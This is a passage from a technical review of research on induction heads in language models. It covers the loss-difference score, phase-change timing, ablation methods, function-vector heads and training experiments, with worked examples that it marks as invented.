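Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. Most of the large changes are on tokens that occur more than once in the passage. The later model is better at predicting repeated sequences, but worse when a repeated token is followed by a different token than before.

The text mentions "The Dursleys" several times, and the phrase is four tokens long, ending in "leys". The loss on a later "leys" drops sharply during the window, because the model can now complete the name from an earlier mention. Hoogland and colleagues saw the same improvement on the pieces of "Dursley" in the two-layer model they tracked.

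The later model does worse on the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" has occurred twice before, both times followed by "Dursley", so it predicts the "D" of "Dursley" and gives less probability to "Potter". Simply learning more English would not explain this mistake, but it is what one would expect from a rule that predicts whatever followed last time. The mistake is much more specific evidence for induction than an average over thousands of tokens, although it comes from one paragraph, and Olsson and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

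### Why the score stays near 0.4

After the window, the loss-difference score stays at about 0.4 nats, even with much more training. It is also about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, which looks odd because larger models nearly always do better than smaller ones.

Olsson and colleagues checked whether the choice of token positions explained why the results differed so little between models. For the large models, they replaced the 500th token with the 8,192nd, the last in the models' context, and compared it with various earlier positions. The results still differed only slightly between models, and for some choices the smaller models did slightly better.

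The larger models do predict better at every position, but they gain their advantage very early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens. From there on, the loss falls by about the same amount in every model. Here are invented figures for two models that behave this way:

| Position in the text | Loss, small model | Loss, large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
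| 50 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The loss-difference score is 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 for the small model and 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 for the large one. The small model gives the right token a probability of about 3.0% at the 50th position and 4.5% at the 500th, while the large model gives it 8.2% and 12.2%. The large model is much better at both positions, but each model's probability grows by the same factor of 1.5.

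Between the first and the 500th token, the loss falls by 4.5 nats in the small model and 5.3 in the large one, so the large model gains more from context as a whole. The score leaves out this extra gain because it starts counting at the 50th token. The 0.4 nats is also a larger share of the loss at the 50th token in the large model (16%) than in the small one (11%).

Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models have more general knowledge and so need less text to identify what they are processing. Larger models should then find it harder to improve their predictions later in the text, because they have already used the easy information. Olsson and colleagues do not know why this added difficulty should so exactly balance the models' greater ability. One possible explanation they give is that general knowledge hardly overlaps with the information available only in the text. For example,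 general knowledge does not supply the name of a minor character in a new story, so small and large models both have to get it from the text.

A score near 0.4 shows that a model has passed through the window, but not how well it uses context.

### A flat score can hide changes

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *From Copying to Composition* that a lot can still change long after the window. Their prompts define endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The model sees three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", and has to produce the form for the fourth, "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example would answer "wug-or-um".

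The researchers studied public training snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. At each one, they blocked attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt and measured how much the preference between the two answers shifted. At first, the ending in the nearest example mattered more than the requested word "many". Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested word came to matter more. The model's accuracy at choosing among the four possible combinations rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

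The reversal begins more than sixty times as far into training as the end of the 2022 study's window. Yang and colleagues did not measure the loss-difference score, so their work does not show whether it stayed flat in OLMo-2-7B. But they found that how a model uses its prompt can change fundamentally very late in training, which is a good reason not to assume that a constant score means a constant mechanism.

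### Does the timing show a cause?

Olsson and colleagues argue that two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by accident in so many models. They think the simplest explanation is that induction heads produce the gain from context. But they describe this evidence as correlational and of medium strength, and list three reasons for caution.

A shared change could produce both effects. Perhaps the window is when a model learns to combine layers in general, which induction heads require. Induction heads would then appear alongside many other mechanisms that also need two layers, and those mechanisms could cause part of the gain.

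The one-layer models do not help to decide this. They cannot form induction heads or any other two-layer mechanism, so both explanations predict that nothing will happen in them. Olsson and colleagues call the one-layer comparison weak because such models could differ from deeper ones in many ways.

The prefix-matching score cannot fully separate the two explanations either, since heads that mainly do other things can score fairly high. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. The top 2% of heads of each kind hardly overlap, but in most of the models they studied, the function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score. A plot of rising prefix-matching scores may therefore include heads that mainly do something else.

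Olsson and colleagues reply with experiments for small models and mainly with an argument from similarity for large ones. In the experiments, which the next two sections describe, they remove heads from trained models and change the architecture so that induction heads can form more easily. For large models, they point out that small and large models go through the same jump, of roughly the same size, and form induction heads during it. If the mechanism differed in large models, they would expect some measurement to show where the difference begins, and none does. But they concede that large models have more heads available to form other two-layer mechanisms, which above some size could together account for more of the jump than induction heads do.

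The evidence is clearer in a much simpler setting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a minimal transformer on an artificial in-context task and describes its training with 19 numbers. Three of them grow large and together make up an induction head, and the loss drops as they grow. When training could change only those three, the loss dropped in much the same way and slightly sooner. No other structure contributes to the drop in this model. The result carries over only partly to language models, because many other skills that help predict ordinary text could develop at the same time.

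### Few snapshots, one data order

Another reason for caution is that the large models have few snapshots. The small models have about 50 within the window. The large models have one at about 2.1 billion tokens, and for those with up to 16 layers the next two are at about 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion. Only one of these three lies inside the window. Two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous, so the coincidence is much less impressive in the large models than in the small ones.

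The 34 runs are also not fully independent, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order. However, Olsson and colleagues repeated the small-model runs on a second dataset, made up only of internet books, and the jump developed in the same way.

The paper's account of training settings is a little inconsistent. The paper states in its main argument that the window of the jump does not match any scheduled change, but its details of the small models place the jump at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was still rising until 1.5 billion. This rise is unlikely to have caused the jump, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and did not jump, but it could have influenced when the jump occurred.

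Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied public Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters and small GPT-2-style models that they trained. In Pythia, the loss-difference score rises most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, which is also when induction heads emerge. In their own models, the one-layer and two-layer versions begin to differ between 32 and 64 million tokens, the same interval in which prefix matching appears in the two-layer version.

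The score and the loss curve thus change together even when the window moves by a factor of more than thirty. A schedule or data order specific to the 2022 models would not easily explain this. The timing is still only coarsely resolved, because the snapshots on either side of each window are a factor of two apart.

Aoyama and Wilcox also used a steadier version of the loss-difference score, which compares the average loss over positions 40 to 60 with the average over positions 450 to 550, rather than the losses at two single positions. Their printed formula sums over 21 × 101 = 2,121 pairs of positions per text but divides by only 200, so implementing it literally would give a score about ten times too large. Their description in words is clear enough to follow instead.

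### A falling baseline

The third caution is that the loss at the 50th token keeps falling through training. Suppose that just after the window a model's loss is 3.5 at the 50th token and 3.1 at the 500th, and that much later these losses are 2.8 and 2.4. The score is 0.4 both times, but the later model has to reduce its loss by 0.4 nats on tokens that are harder to predict. It may have needed new mechanisms that formed long after the induction heads.

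Olsson and colleagues consider the claim that induction heads supply most of the gain at the time of the jump better supported than the claim that they still do so at the end of training. That seems right. Even a perfect match between the score and loss curves in the window would not show which heads matter 100 billion tokens later.

Barez and colleagues point out that removing heads from a finished model shows what the model needs at that one snapshot. It does not show that forming the heads gave the model the ability in the first place, and answering that question requires the training record.

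### What comes before the jump

Hoogland and colleagues give a fuller account of how the change builds up. They divided the training of their two-layer attention-only model, which has about 3 million parameters, into stages. They placed the boundaries where the estimated local learning coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling, rather than using heads or the loss difference. This coefficient measures how complex the model is, and is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected. After setting the boundaries, they looked at what the model had learned in each stage.

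| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use positions and predicts common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form in the first layer |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two induction heads form in the second layer, and the loss-difference score improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

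The stage boundaries come from an independent measurement, so the match between induction heads and the loss difference in the fourth stage is not built into the method, as it partly was in the 2022 study. The order of the stages also fits the two-head mechanism, because the heads that will later form the circuit start to read from and write to shared parts of the residual stream in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions show any sign of induction.

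In this model, the later induction heads begin to combine with earlier heads well before the loss difference improves, so the jump is not simply the moment when layers start to work together. Learning to combine layers may still be necessary for the jump. However, the model has only two layers and no MLPs, which leaves little room for other two-layer mechanisms that might matter in a large model.

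Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. The first four stages appeared in the learning coefficient every time. This partly makes up for the reliance on single runs in 2022, but the comparison across seeds covers the loss and the learning coefficient, not the heads' scores.

A one-layer model learned token pairs and common short sequences at about the same time as the two-layer model, and its loss curve also has a noticeable bump. A bump in the loss is therefore not enough to identify induction heads. Anyone looking for the window in which they form should check the prefix-matching scores too.

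### Comparing finished models

If induction heads drive the gain from context, models with better induction heads might gain more. Saldaña Ulloa tested this on the eight small models from an earlier table by comparing each model's best prefix-matching score with its gain on an artificial copying task. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.57 (p = 0.139). If there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 14% of the time.

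The correlation of 0.57 is only weak evidence for or against a link. With eight models, it would need to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and its approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The scores are also very close together, so the ranking depends on small differences between nearly perfect heads. Several of the models belong to the same family, so they amount to fewer than eight independent cases. The gain comes from a copying task, so even a strong correlation would not have shown a link with the loss-difference score on ordinary text.

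The comparison also includes no models from before the window. All eight had finished training and had strong induction heads. A relation between having such heads and gaining from context would appear mainly in a comparison of models from before and after the window.

Aoyama and colleagues found that the final loss on held-out text does not steadily rise or fall as induction heads emerge later in training.

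## Removing high-scoring heads

Comparing trained models can show only that strong induction heads and a large gain from context occur together. To test whether a model needs its high-scoring heads, researchers disable them and measure how its performance changes. The result depends heavily on how they disable the heads and what they measure. Two studies that selected heads by the same kind of score reached nearly opposite conclusions about in-context learning.

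### Ways to disable a head

Setting a head's output to zero removes more than the information the head carries. Suppose a head writes 5.2 along one direction of the residual stream when it has found a match and 4.8 when it has not. The information is in the difference of 0.4, but zeroing the head shifts the value by about 5. Later layers that never received a value near 0 in training may compute the wrong thing because of that shift alone.

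Mean ablation would write 5.0 every time. Later layers then receive a normal value that no longer depends on whether there was a match. The information removed depends on which texts are used to compute the average. Yin and Steinhardt average over few-shot prompts, so their replacement keeps anything a head writes on all such prompts, perhaps a signal that the text is a list of examples. Crosbie and Shutova average over 500 long samples of ordinary English sentences, so their replacement would remove that signal too. Yin and Steinhardt's findings also held when they replaced the output with zeros or with the output of a randomly chosen other head.

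In a model without MLPs, pattern-preserving ablation amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through the removed head. The effects of removing different heads are then nearly additive, so the method is well suited to measuring how much each head contributes to a total.

A fourth method leaves the head in place and blocks its attention to chosen positions by setting their raw attention scores to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. This can test whether the head's attention to the induction target matters, rather than its other behavior. But softmax shares the freed weight among the remaining positions. If a head puts 0.9 on the target, 0.06 on the start token and 0.04 on an unrelated "maple", blocking the target leaves 0.6 on the start token and 0.4 on "maple". The head now copies "maple" with ten times its former weight, so the damage may exceed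 the loss of the induction pattern. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this by leaving the attention weights unchanged and zeroing only the head's output.

Bajaj and colleagues also use the name "mean ablation", but they replace a head's raw attention scores with their mean. The head then attends evenly to all earlier positions and still writes an average of everything it has read.

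### Random heads and backup heads

Removing any large set of heads harms a model, so researchers compare the damage from removing high-scoring heads with the damage from removing the same number of random heads. Crosbie and Shutova choose random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones, while Bajaj and colleagues only require that the random heads rank outside the top 300 by induction score.

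If removing the high-scoring heads does more damage than removing the random ones, the model depends on those particular heads, but not necessarily for copying. A high-scoring head may have another function on ordinary text, as the translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model does, and removing the head also removes that function.

Removing one head at a time can also make an important head look unimportant, because backup heads like those in GPT-2 small may take over its function. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with ten examples of a pattern. Removing the head with the highest prefix-matching score made little difference, but removing more than three of the top heads effectively disabled the model's ability to detect the pattern.

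Removing heads in groups solves this problem, but large groups do more general damage and are more likely to include heads of other kinds. Removing heads also affects whatever depends on them. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed heads that identify the surrounding context, induction heads got worse at learning from the prompt, even though the induction heads themselves were left intact.

### Small models lose almost all of the gain

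Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each on 10,000 texts, removing one head at a time from their small models. In the attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads, from the start of the window in which these heads form until the end of training.

The case is strong for attention-only models because few other explanations are possible. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits in such a model are a sum of one term for each head and one term for the current token. The current token's term is the same wherever the token appears, so it cannot make later tokens easier to predict. The whole gain must come from the heads, and pattern-preserving ablation measures each head's share almost directly.

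This accounting does not work for models with MLPs. Removing a head might shift an MLP's input enough to break its neurons, even if the head had no useful function. Conversely, an MLP might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one. Removing each in turn would then make both look unimportant. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence clear that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive that they are its main source.

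Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models. A full set of ablations requires one run per head, and they estimate that the total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large requires about 21 times as much compute.

As a second measure, Olsson and colleagues checked whether removing a head reversed the change in the 10,000 token losses between the start and end of the window. Removing an induction head partly undid the change. The paper does not explain two of the results. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head had a similar effect, though it was not an induction head and developed only in the second half of training. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the loss-difference score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

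Removing most of the other heads raised the loss-difference score, as if the model had become better at using context. This happened because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from something earlier in the text. For example, an intact model might have a loss of 3.5 at the 50th token and 3.1 at the 500th, which gives a score of 0.4. Removing a head that supports prediction from general knowledge might raise these losses to 3.8 and 3.3. The loss rises less at the 500th token because the model can recover some of the lost predictions by copying from the longer context. The score is now 0.5, although the model is worse at both positions. A change in the score is therefore hard to interpret unless the two losses are reported with it.

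### Pattern tasks and language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova tested the few-shot accuracy of much larger models. They mean-ablated the top 1% and top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B (about 10 and 31 heads) and in InternLM2-20B, another open-weight model (about 23 and 69 of 2,304 heads).

The first tasks use patterns whose labels a model cannot easily guess from its training. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" is labeled "Foo" and four random letters are labeled "Bar". The recursion task uses sequences like "V D D D", and the center-embedding task uses ones like "X B V B X". In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". Without examples, both models perform at about chance.

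The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the four-way task:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, center-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
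| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, center-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
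| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing ten high-scoring heads out of 1,024 eliminates most of what Llama-3-8B gains from examples on the letter tasks, while removing ten random heads from the same layers has a much smaller effect. On the two-label word pairs, performance barely changes when ten high-scoring heads are removed but drops 30 points when 31 are removed. Either the remaining high-scoring heads compensate when only ten are removed, or the task depends less on any one of them.

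InternLM2-20B depends less on its top-ranked heads. On the letter tasks, removing 69 heads hurts accuracy hardly more than removing 23, and accuracy stays well above the 50% chance level. Some other part of the model must account for the remaining accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova then blocked the induction pattern and left the heads otherwise intact. In the word-pair tasks, they stopped each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token of its own category. Colons and labels counted as categories, as did fruits and animals. In the letter tasks, they blocked only labels, line breaks and colons. Blocking the pattern in the top 1% of heads did about as much damage as removing those heads. With the top 3%, the models differed. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the two-label word pairs fell to 82.2% with blocking, compared with 69.4% with removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking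 did more damage than removal, and repetition accuracy fell to 61.2%, compared with 72.5%.

Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads mainly use the induction pattern and that InternLM2-20B's heads depend on it especially. Blocking also shifts a head's attention to other positions, which could be another reason it did more harm than mean ablation in InternLM2-20B. A blocked head may write misleading content, while a mean-ablated head writes a neutral average.

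The test is also not specific to induction. At the final colon of the prompt, where the model must answer, the tokens that followed earlier colons are the labels, so blocking them hides every earlier label from these heads. A head that learned the task from the labels without induction would fail just as badly.

On language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top-scoring 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On movie-review sentiment, the cut was 113%, which means the examples made the model less accurate. The exception was a hate-speech task, where removing the induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

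They also replaced "Yes" and "No" with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the labels had no useful meaning. Llama-3-8B could still learn three of the tasks, and removing the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on each by around 20%. Removing 3% did not reduce it further. Results for InternLM2-20B were broadly similar, except on coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). On that task, removing a random 3% of heads reduced the benefit of examples more than removing the top 3%, partly because the random removal improved accuracy without examples.

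These experiments show that high-scoring heads matter for few-shot accuracy on these tasks. They do not separate the heads' induction behavior from anything else those heads do, and Crosbie and Shutova note that other mechanisms may also contribute.

### Heads that carry the task

Function-vector heads were already known to support few-shot prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads by their effect on the answer, without using an attention pattern. Their method has three steps:

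1. They run the model on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as country and capital, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that France might be paired with Cairo, which makes the model less likely to give the right answer to the final question.
3. While the model reads the shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

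The average rise over many tasks is the head's function-vector score. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads, the highest score is about 0.05. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top ten heads to form a "function vector" for each task, then added this vector to the residual stream while the model read a question with no examples. On six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The sample included only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

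On few-shot prompts, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which looks like induction. On repeated random tokens, only three of the ten have fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.56, 0.49 and 0.31). Several of the others attend this way on few-shot prompts but not on random repeats. Selecting heads by prefix-matching score would therefore have missed most of the heads that matter most for conveying the task.

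Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-2-7B, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. They used 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, 26 of them to compute function-vector scores. They tested accuracy on the other 11 and eight new tasks, 19 in all. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The function-vector heads lay slightly deeper in the models.

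They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring on each measure. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads became more similar as more heads were removed, possibly because the two sets overlapped more.

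To separate the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment "with exclusion". They removed induction heads but spared any in the top 2% of function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads but spared any in the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

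On this evidence, the induction heads that matter for few-shot prompts are mostly those that also encode the task in a function vector. This could explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they selected heads by prefix matching without checking for function vectors. But the two studies also used different tasks. When the possible answers are "Foo" and "Bar", the correct answer is already in the prompt, so a head only needs to find and copy the right label. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a new word, the answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

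The comparison also favors function-vector heads somewhat. They are selected by how much they help produce the right answer on few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation tests, whereas induction heads are selected by their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and ablation reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it. The random control may matter too. Unless the random draws also excluded the top twenty function-vector heads in Pythia-6.9B, removing 20% of the model's heads at random would remove about four of them. A set of induction heads that includes none of the twenty but does as much damage as the random set would then be more important than the random result suggests.

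Not all function-vector heads are helpful either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidates in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the labels in the examples. Some candidates, called "cancellers", pushed against the right answer, and zeroing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. Removing helpful and harmful heads together measures only their net effect.

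### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they measured the loss-difference score on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large text collection. In their models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the score more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In their models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

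The result for the smallest models fits poorly with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads supply nearly all of the gain in small models. However, the strongest part of that finding concerns models without MLPs, and all twelve of Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLPs. Removing heads by percentage also suits small models poorly, since the top 2% of heads in Pythia-70M is a single head.

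*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) explains the split between the measures by tracking how much each removal raises the loss at every position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurts early predictions more than removing induction heads does, but its effect then largely levels off, while the effect of removing induction heads keeps growing with position.

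Damage that is equal at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out of the loss-difference score, as these invented figures show:

| Heads removed | Loss at the 50th token | Loss at the 500th token | Loss-difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Removing the induction heads halves the score, because these heads have few earlier occurrences to copy from at the 50th token and more later in the text. Removing the function-vector heads does at least as much damage at both positions, but the score does not reflect it.

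Few-shot accuracy has a different limitation. It measures only whether the model's final answer is right, and a ten-example prompt for translating words contains few repeats that would help with that answer.

The same high-scoring heads can therefore be important for the loss difference and nearly irrelevant to few-shot accuracy, and both results are correct. Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads drive in-context learning concerned the loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments are evidence against extending that claim to few-shot accuracy in larger models, at least for tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, but they are much weaker evidence against the original claim.

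Agreement between two measures can also mislead. Saldaña Ulloa tried to compare damage to a model's comprehension with damage to its production of text, but both scores contained the log-probability of the correct token. That term alone explained most of their variation, so the two seemed linked whatever the ablation did, and he withdrew the comparison. Few-shot accuracy and the loss difference also come from the model's next-token probabilities, so a removal severe enough to disrupt these generally could affect both. In Saldaña Ulloa's work, removing the induction circuit did not change a measure of how models handle the written forms of words, so the damage from removing induction heads is at least not completely general.

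### Recall and speech

If induction heads matter most where the answer can be copied, removing them should hurt most on tasks that consist of copying. Bajaj and colleagues tested this with serial recall, the reproduction of a list in its original order. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by its copy, and the model had to reproduce the last list. Two families of models could do it. The table shows how often a model, having recalled one letter, went on to the letter that came next in the list:

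| Model | Intact | Top 50 removed | Random 50 | Top 100 removed | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing the 50 top-ranked heads clearly does more damage than removing 50 random ones. With 100 removed, the random control also collapses in three of the four models, so the useful evidence about induction comes from the smaller removals. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing random heads does more damage than removing the top heads.

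Another experiment by Bajaj and colleagues used a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by the list's middle word again. An induction head should favor the word that came after that word in the list. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the list would give each word 0.002. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, removing 100 top-ranked heads reduced the probability of the next word from 0.071 to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads reduced it almost as much, to 0.005. The contrast was much clearer in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, where the probability was about 0.014 after removing top-ranked heads and 0.069 after removing random ones.

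In most models, removing random heads made the next word more likely than in the intact model. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the lower-ranked heads normally work against copying. Their results for removing more than 100 heads add little, because the same few values recur almost exactly from 100 to 300.

In the speech recognition models studied in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, a small trained component converts recorded speech into vectors that a language model can process like tokens. The language model is not trained on speech. As it generates the transcript, the spoken words act as the first copy and the written words as the second, so an induction head can attend from the word just written to the next spoken one.

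The researchers took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text tokens and blocked their attention to the speech. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. The ranges cover three training runs:

| Language model | Intact | Top 10 heads blocked | Random 10 heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
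| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

Removing random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Gemma's much larger loss is hard to compare with the others because ten heads are about 5% of its total but 1.5% or less of the total in the other two models. Still, a score computed on random text tokens identified heads that matter for processing audio, in models whose language component never trained on audio. This is good evidence that the score can identify heads that do something more general than repeat text.

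The same study shows that removing a single head can exaggerate its importance. In Llama 3.2-3B, two heads in one layer read the same speech and write in roughly opposite directions, so each partly cancels the other's output. Blocking the first head alone raised the error rate to between 45% and 56%, but blocking both left it between 3.8% and 7.2%. Most of the damage from blocking only the first head came from the second head's uncancelled output.

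The researchers also tried the opposite of ablation, multiplying the output of the top 3% of heads by 1.5. They tested the models on noisy recordings, where the models tend to add words that nobody said. The average error rate fell from 41.9% to 39.9% in Llama and from 39.6% to 38.5% in Ministral, but rose slightly in Gemma. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen heads raised the error rate in all three models.

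### Heads that change type during training

Ablating heads in a finished model cannot show whether its function-vector heads were always separate from its induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction and function-vector scores across eight training snapshots of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rise sharply, then level off or decline slightly. Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000 and strengthen gradually until training ends. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear and keeps improving long after their scores stop rising.

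Many of the heads that become function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that remain induction heads. Their induction scores then fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. This is not very surprising, because function-vector heads appear so much later that a head could make the reverse change only after most induction heads had formed.

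Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why induction scores fall in some heads that become function-vector heads. Induction may be a stepping stone that heads give up when they learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may keep doing induction but add other functions, which spreads their attention over more positions and lowers the score. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still does serious damage, which would be surprising if the useful mechanism were a mixture of the two. But the first explanation does not account for function-vector heads whose induction scores are low throughout training. They suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training and observing how this affects the development of function-vector heads.

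## Experiments that change the training

Researchers can also test whether models need induction heads by changing the training and comparing the resulting models. Some changes make induction easier to learn, others alter how often text repeats in the training data, and one removes the reward for copying.

### Induction in a single layer

A one-layer model has trouble with induction because the key at each position holds no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to supply this information. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

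k′(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, and k′(j) is the key the head uses. Each head learns its own α, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a share between 0 and 1.

In the "violet anchor seven violet" example, suppose a "violet" query has a raw attention score of 10 with a "violet" key and 0 with any other. If the head has learned a share of 0.1, the score from the last "violet" to "anchor" is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because "violet" comes before "anchor". The first "violet" gets 0.1 × 10 = 1. After softmax, almost all the attention goes to "anchor", the induction target. With a share of 0.5, "anchor" and both copies of "violet" would tie at 5, so the head has to learn a small share.

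Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models with smeared keys show a jump in the loss-difference score, and that two-layer models with smeared keys show it earlier than usual. Both results are expected if induction heads produce the jump, because models with smeared keys don't need to build a previous-token head first.

The one-layer result is much stronger evidence than the two changes occurring together in ordinary training. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine layers cannot explain its jump.

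But smeared keys also allow other rules. A head could attend to a token because the word before it is related to the current word, without an exact match. The experiment therefore supports induction only in a broad sense, and only in small models. Olsson and colleagues measured the loss difference here, not few-shot accuracy.

### Predicting when the score rises

Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each weight update) and the context size without changing the architecture. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of web text, and also included six public Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

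For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head against training time and fitted three straight segments to the curve, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. They defined the point of emergence as where the first two segments meet. This is the start of the rise, so it comes earlier than the point where the slope is steepest.

They then fitted a formula to the emergence points of 35 models, with B for batch size and C for context size:

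updates to emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update processes B × C tokens, so multiplying by B × C gives the amount of text:

tokens to emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

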